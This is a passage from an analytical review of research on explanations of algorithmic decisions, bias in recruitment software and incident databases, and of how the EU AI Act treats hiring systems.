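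Other figures also call for caution. The fairness averages lie outside the stated scale of −2 to 2. The share of people who wished to contest the decision rose from 43% to 66% with Shapley values. The paper reports that this rise is not significant, but in groups of 100 it would be highly significant. If the percentages are right, even the counterfactual group's rise from 20% to 37% was significant, which would contradict the main conclusion. The negative comments include every kind of criticism, so they don't show how many people noticed the sexism.

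Explaining to people how to do better next time seems to reduce their criticism of an unfair decision. People given no explanation criticised the sexist decision as often as those given Shapley values, perhaps because they had seen gender in the list of inputs.

### The reader's gender and education

John-Mathews then left out the counterfactuals and compared readers of the other two explanations. When the algorithm used gender, negative comments rose from 34% to 49% among women and from 46% to 56% among men. They rose from 46% to 62% among people with higher education and from 31% to 40% among the rest. Only the increases for women and the more educated were significant, so he concludes that explanations have more denunciatory power for these groups.

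This is a common statistical mistake. With roughly 100 people in each group, 15 points is not significantly more than 10. The fairness ratings point the same way, falling by 0.5 among women and 0.2 among men, but the men had to imagine being a woman, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

More interestingly, he reports that critics without higher education more often objected to the algorithm from outside, for example by writing that a bank's decision should be more human (43% of their criticisms, against 17% for the more educated). To call a decision sexist, a reader usually has to use details from the explanation. If people with less education do this less often, a company that relies on explanations to expose unfairness will mostly hear from people who were already well equipped to complain.

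### More regulation or more testing

John-Mathews sees two ways forward. In one, regulators define interpretability independently of users' reactions, and experts or auditors check algorithms against that definition. In the other, the market in explanations becomes even freer, and designers also test explanations for denunciatory power by simulating unfair decisions and checking whether people with different backgrounds notice them.

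The regulatory route is difficult from the start because the paper itself says that a good explanation depends on who is asking and why. Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) go further and argue that explanations may emerge from particular people using the model in a particular setting, rather than exist inside the model. However, an auditor can avoid much of this difficulty. To find the kind of sexism seen in the experiment, she can change the applicant's gender and rerun the algorithm, which is essentially how John-Mathews found his case.

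The market route quickly becomes expensive. To test four explanations for three kinds of discrimination on four types of reader, with and without the unfair decision, a company would need 96 groups, or 9,600 people at 100 per group. It would also have to anticipate the discrimination and then choose the explanation that brings it the most complaints. A company seems unlikely to do that unless a regulator requires it, so the market route probably depends on the first route.

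### Invented refusals and real applicants

None of the participants risked losing a loan. John-Mathews, Balagué and Cardon (2019) had already noted on a poster about the thesis that users overstate their ethical preferences in digital matters. Random assignment removes this problem only if people exaggerate equally in every group, but they may well exaggerate more when the scenario suggests sexism.

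Real applicants might also read more carefully. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) reviews research suggesting that the severity of possible harm affects how many errors people tolerate and how much human oversight they expect. People could therefore scrutinize a refused mortgage much more closely than an imaginary €1,500. Although the surveys provide decent evidence about what each explanation leaves out, they don't reliably indicate how many refused applicants would complain.

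Results on more concrete tasks are not much more encouraging. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that explanations did not help users detect fraud or match papers with peer reviewers.

### Replies and later experiments

Later researchers have mostly studied the same questions without responding to John-Mathews directly. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment on AI predictions of prices, with results that partly agree with his. Neither the importance of each variable nor single-value counterfactuals significantly improved understanding compared with no explanation. Only counterfactuals that gave a range did, and they also made participants rely on the AI more often. John-Mathews's counterfactuals had also given ranges but did not significantly improve understanding, so the format alone is unlikely to explain the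 improvement.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that people's natural reading of a counterfactual can be wrong when the model is complex. For example, an applicant who learns that she should have asked for €3,500 may conclude that asking for more is better, but in the points table €4,500 would earn only 37 points, fewer than the €1,500 she originally requested.

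The best counter-evidence is *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions. With explanations about fairness, participants made significantly fairer decisions on several metrics, with almost no loss of accuracy, although the study could not establish why. The participants were making the decisions, so the result does not show that the explanations would help a prisoner contest a refusal. It does suggest that explanations can direct attention to unfairness when they are designed to.

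Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, argue that a post-hoc explanation can also shift some of the blame for a result onto the people judged, by making them seem to have been in control. An applicant who knows that a shorter term would have got her the loan may look as if she simply applied badly. Like John-Mathews, they prefer readable models and binding regulation. Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025), in *Making Power Explicable in AI*, likewise start from four cases in which explanation techniques failed to put ethics into practice, and look for the cause in power.

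Huang and Grote are also pessimistic about current counterfactuals, partly because these are an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. As an improvement, they propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. The woman in the experiment could then ask what would have happened if she were a man, though she would still have to suspect sexism first.

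### Tools for looking inside networks

The 2022 paper on fairness expressed hope for tools that would open up a network's inner layers to the participants in its critical space. Explanations that use only a model's inputs and outputs cannot do this, and *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that they are often unreliable and that adversaries can exploit them to produce misleading accounts of harmful decisions. Research on the inside of networks has advanced considerably, especially for language models. Specialists can often identify what a component responds to, then alter the component and observe how the output changes. This partly fulfils the hope expressed in the fairness paper, but mainly for experts with full access to the model. A job applicant or an outside critic rarely has that access, and would still need an expert to interpret the results.

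## Practice in firms: recruitment algorithms, recorded incidents and regulation

Rejected applicants can rarely prove discrimination on their own, so detecting it depends heavily on whether the people who built the software looked for it. Christine Balagué's evidence on this comes from interviews with 20 designers of recruitment algorithms at start-ups and large companies. Balagué presents the results in the slides that divide AI ethics into three phases. Dares, the French labour ministry's research and statistics department, hosts the slides on its website, so the findings have probably reached some officials who work on employment.

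### What the designers worried about

The recruitment programs split a CV into blocks, such as education and experience, and compare each block with the job offer. They do this partly by measuring how closely related two concepts are, so a candidate who worked at the bank BNP counts as close to finance even if the CV never uses that word. The result may be a score, a ranking or a suggested career path.

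| Risk | What the designers feared | What they did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Bias linked to age, sex, neighbourhood, career gaps, pregnancy, disability or illness, and rejection of unusual candidates | Removed age, sex, nationality and neighbourhood (some removed more), gave scores instead of a yes or no, let recruiters read applications anonymously |
| Personal data | Breaches of EU data protection law, problems with storage | Asked for consent, deleted photos and addresses, consulted the French data protection authority, used French or European servers |
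| Biased data | Unreliable CVs, poor labelling by outside workers, too few or unrepresentative cases | Collected more varied data, including refusals and the reasons for them |
| Repetition of past hiring | Copying the biases in earlier careers | Used algorithms that do not rely on historical data |

One worry was that when a job offer is in French, the software tends to favour CVs in French, because the models compare texts more easily within one language than across two. Deleting the candidate's nationality does not fix this.

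No interviewee mentioned Fair ML, explainability or rethinking the categories as a solution. None listed opacity or the opinions that designers build into their algorithms as risks, although the literature discusses both at length.

*L'intelligence artificielle peut-elle être une innovation responsable ?* (Vuarin, Gomes Lopes and Massé, 2023) reviews 207 articles on AI and responsible innovation. It cites fieldwork in which developers knew several ethical concepts, but none of their companies had really equipped itself to act on them. This suggests that the problem is not designers' ignorance of the research.

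Silence in an interview is also weak evidence, since a designer who was not asked about fairness metrics might still use them. In her slides, Balagué does not give her questions or say how she found the interviewees, when the interviews took place or how many people gave each answer. The answers about good practice need similar caution, because a company that sells recruitment software has an interest in saying that it takes discrimination seriously.

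Some of the remedies come close to Fair ML. Designers who clean the training data intervene before training, one of the three points at which Fair ML operates. But nobody seems to compare afterwards how the resulting algorithm treats men and women.

### Why deleting a variable can fail

Without that comparison, a designer cannot know whether the deletion worked, because other details in a CV can stand in for the deleted one. In its discussion of Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, Harvard University's *Into the Abyss* mentions postcodes, membership of associations and hobbies as details that can influence hiring decisions in this way.

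Suppose, for example, that 100 men and 100 women, all equally suitable, applied to a company. The recruiters hired 60% of the men and 30% of the women. They ignored career gaps, which 10 of the men and 40 of the women had.

| | Men | Women | Hired in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career gap | 10 (6 hired) | 40 (12 hired) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| No career gap | 90 (54 hired) | 60 (18 hired) | 72 of 150 (48%) |

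The recruiters never penalized career gaps, but a program trained on these records without data on sex will give lower scores to people with gaps, because they were hired less often. If the company then interviews only candidates without a gap, it will interview 90% of the men and 60% of the women.

Some interviewees also removed career gaps. But a program can combine many weak clues, such as part-time work, a sports club or word choice, and removing them all would remove most of the CV.

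It can be better to keep the applicants' sex in the training data. The program then learns that the company hired 60% of men and 30% of women whether or not they had a gap, so the gap makes no difference. The designer can enter the same sex for every new applicant, and all of them get the same score. Statisticians call the bias that comes from leaving sex out omitted-variable bias. The designers listed it among their risks, but their main remedy for discrimination can cause it. Keeping the variable fails when a stand-in is so closely tied to sex that the data cannot separate the two.

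Deleting gender data also makes auditing harder. Some designers removed it to protect candidates' privacy, but a company that no longer knows which candidates are women cannot calculate their acceptance rate.

The other remedies have similar weaknesses. Scores may give unusual candidates a better chance than a yes-or-no decision would, but only if the recruiter reads far enough down the list. If she always interviews just the top ten, the score has the same effect as a yes or no. An algorithm that ignores historical data still needs criteria, which usually come from the recruiter or the designer, who may have the same prejudices as the people who made the old decisions.

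### The designer, the recruiter or the algorithm

The interviewees disagreed about who should answer for an unfair result, and Balagué describes the outcome as a passing back and forth of responsibility.

Some said the designer is responsible, because recruiters have unconscious biases and the designer has to restrain the algorithm. Recruiters may also ask for things a designer should first check with a lawyer, such as a blacklist of particular people.

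Others held the recruiter responsible. In their view, the recruiter decides what to anonymise, which reasons for refusal are acceptable, whether to reject candidates with unusual careers and whether to give candidates feedback, and also judges how likeable someone is.

A third answer was that the algorithm itself is ethical because it does not take looks into account, treats a cleaning job the same way as a post for a top expert in Brazil, and can promote diversity through positive discrimination.

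The last answer is the least convincing. A program that receives no photo cannot favour good-looking candidates, but one that learns from recruiters' past choices can learn their preferences, as other interviewees feared. Positive discrimination also requires knowing which candidates belong to the disadvantaged group, and many of the designers delete that information.

Both of the other answers have some merit, since designers choose the data and recruiters choose the people. The danger is that each relies on the other. A designer might make anonymous applications optional because the choice belongs to the recruiter, who then leaves the option off because she assumes the software is already neutral.

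### A fairer recommender system

Balagué had tried something close to Fair ML herself. At a marketing conference in Rome in June 2019, she and El Mehdi Rochd presented a study of recommender systems, which suggest products to customers. According to the abstract in Institut Louis Bachelier's *BALAGUE Christine*, they compared the fairness of several existing methods on a dataset from the entertainment industry, then proposed a new system meant to be fairer "without compromising the recommendation systems performance".

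The abstract contains no figures and no definition of fairness, so the claim is hard to judge. A recommender can be unfair to customers, if it serves some groups worse than others, or to producers, if it rarely shows the work of lesser-known artists. Making a system fairer to one may not make it fairer to the other.

"Performance" is ambiguous too. Suppose a film service has 900 customers with mainstream tastes, who like 80% of its suggestions, and 100 with unusual tastes, who like only 50%. The average is 77%. If a new system lowers the first figure to 79% and raises the second to 60%, the average is 77.1%, so the service can truthfully report that performance has not fallen. The gap between the groups has shrunk from 30 points to 19, but nine customers in ten now get slightly worse suggestions. Most people would probably accept that trade-off.

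The claim also seems to conflict with the 2022 paper on fairness, in which Balagué and her co-authors list lost performance as a drawback of technical corrections. Both can be true if the loss depends on the data, as it almost certainly does.

The study seems to have had little follow-up. Her CV, *Christine Balague*, lists it as a conference talk, along with a seminar on the same theme two months earlier. In 2022 she spoke at the same annual conference about how consumers' perceptions of the ethics of machine learning affect their use of AI products. This matters to companies because they have more reason to pay for a fairer recommender if their customers notice the difference.

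### 567 incidents and the draft AI law

Interviews and company data only show what firms are willing to share, but records of AI incidents can fill some of the gaps. In *Confronter la proposition de réglementation européenne aux incidents éthiques de l’IA*, Mercadal, John-Mathews and Balagué (2021) used such records to examine the AI law that the European Commission proposed in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk, banned some uses and set strict duties for others.

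They assembled 567 ethical incidents from 2010 to 2021, in Europe and elsewhere, from a collection by Charles Pownall and the AI Incident Database. They added several measures of their own to compare the incidents with the draft's provisions. They wanted to know whether the draft matched what companies and other users of AI actually do, and how lawmakers could improve it.

This is a sensible way to test a draft law. Lawmakers tend to regulate the harms they can imagine, and a list of real cases may include others. Even an incomplete list can reveal a gap if it contains one well-documented harm that no article covers.

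Using the list to decide which harms matter most is much riskier. Similar databases in aviation and computer security inspired the AI Incident Database, according to Partnership on AI's *When AI Systems Fail*. But airlines have to report serious incidents, whereas collections of AI incidents rely largely on what journalists find out. Car crashes happen in public, but a hiring algorithm can reject women for years without anyone outside the company noticing. Amazon's tool became widely known only after people familiar with the project spoke to Reuters.

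The distortion could be large. If 30 hiring algorithms discriminated and 10 self-driving cars crashed, but the press discovered only one of the algorithms and all of the crashes, the database would make crashes look ten times as common as discriminatory hiring algorithms. They would actually be a third as common. Countries with a large English-language press will probably also be overrepresented, which matters for a study of a European law.

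*Learning about AI ethics from cases* (Knight, McGrath and colleagues, 2025) also reports gaps in the existing collections. The missing cases are mostly ones that companies keep to themselves, so mandatory reporting would help more than adding cases from the same sources, which would not fill the gaps.

The other limit is that the cases end in 2021, before the public began to use chatbots and image generators on a large scale. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. In 2026 they banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, justifies this ban partly by the widespread use of such systems since the original law. So the lawmakers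 did roughly what Mercadal and colleagues had done when they compared the text with recorded harms and looked for what it left out.

### What the AI Act requires of recruitment software

The EU published the final AI Act in July 2024. The Act classifies CV-sorting software as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. Its developers, which the Act calls providers, must use data that meet quality criteria, look for and correct biases that could lead to discrimination, and keep technical documentation that lets authorities check compliance. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) adds that a qualified human must take part in the final hiring decision.

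As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 8 July, postponed them. The Brussels Times still gave the original date later in August. The rules for recruitment systems now apply from 2 December 2027, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out.

One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 the only such standard for high-risk systems covered quality management, so firms still have little official guidance on how much testing for bias is enough.

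Since February 2025 the Act has prohibited emotion recognition in the workplace. The ban might well affect the video interviews in the 2022 paper's example, if the software treats a candidate's smile as a sign of her mood.

The amending law is also relevant to the habit of deleting variables. Its Article 4a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets a provider process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, not share them with other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Sex and age are not among these specially protected data, so a company needs no exception to record them, though ordinary data protection rules still apply.

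This is much better than deletion alone, because the company can hide a characteristic from the algorithm and still use it in an audit. The Act had allowed this for providers of high-risk systems from the start. The amendment extends the permission to employers and to other kinds of AI, on the grounds that biases can also result from how an organisation uses a system. According to the Official Journal of the European Union, providers should be able to rely on the permission while they prepare for their upcoming duties. It is less clear how far a French company could use it to record ethnic origin, which French rules generally forbid.

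The Act resolves part of the designers' dispute about responsibility by giving duties to the provider and the employer, and none to the algorithm. Providers must look for bias, but Article 4a only permits employers to do so. Start-ups, which were among the firms in Balagué's interviews, may document their systems on a simplified form.

None of the designers proposed giving explanations, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them. The experiments with refused loans suggest that the form of this explanation will matter a lot.

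### Self-regulation in the meantime

Until December 2027, firms will largely decide for themselves how to test recruitment software. Anti-discrimination laws still apply, and the European Commission invites companies to follow the main rules early through a voluntary scheme, the AI Pact.

A 2023 article in the French journal *Vie & sciences de l'entreprise* addresses this kind of approach. Its title translates as "A self-regulatory framework for AI ethics: opportunities and challenges". The German research library TIB lists it alongside papers that are all by John-Mathews, so he is very probably an author. It is uncertain whether Balagué co-wrote it, so it should not be taken as her view without better evidence.

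Her position on self-regulation varies with the industry. In the 2022 paper, she and her co-authors doubted that designers would correct unfair algorithms without a binding mechanism. She was more hopeful in a report on digital advertising with Marion Seigneurin and Kevin Mellet, which drew on about twenty interviews with agencies, platforms, industry bodies and others. According to the summary from Institut Louis Bachelier, they see responsible practices emerging among some companies and think the industry's self-regulation could help these spread. The difference may be partly due to the choice of interviewees, who were already active in responsible advertising and so were well placed to describe good practice but could not show how common it is.

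Self-regulation works better when outsiders have a measure for comparing companies. The Good in Tech chair planned to build a scale for this purpose, according to Institut Louis Bachelier. In May 2023, Balagué presented "A framework for responsible digital innovation" at a conference in Paris. The presentation appears to be a product of this work.

Vuarin and colleagues argue that a concept changes what companies do only when a theory, the people who promote it and practical tools reinforce one another. Responsible innovation lacks practical tools, although it has plenty of theory and many promoters, who often compete. A scoring framework of this kind could supply one, but it could also reward the wrong things. For example, a recruitment company might gain points for deleting sex from its files, even though this would make discrimination harder to detect.

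The research group also planned a more direct tool, the AI Autopsy Platform, as an attempt at a critical space, but it has left little public trace since 2022. John-Mathews went on to work at Giskard, a company that tests AI models. Such testing resembles the experimental step of the critical space more than the debate that was supposed to follow. A client who pays for a test can usually decide what the testers look for and who sees the results, whereas the critical space was meant to give users and outside critics a say in both.
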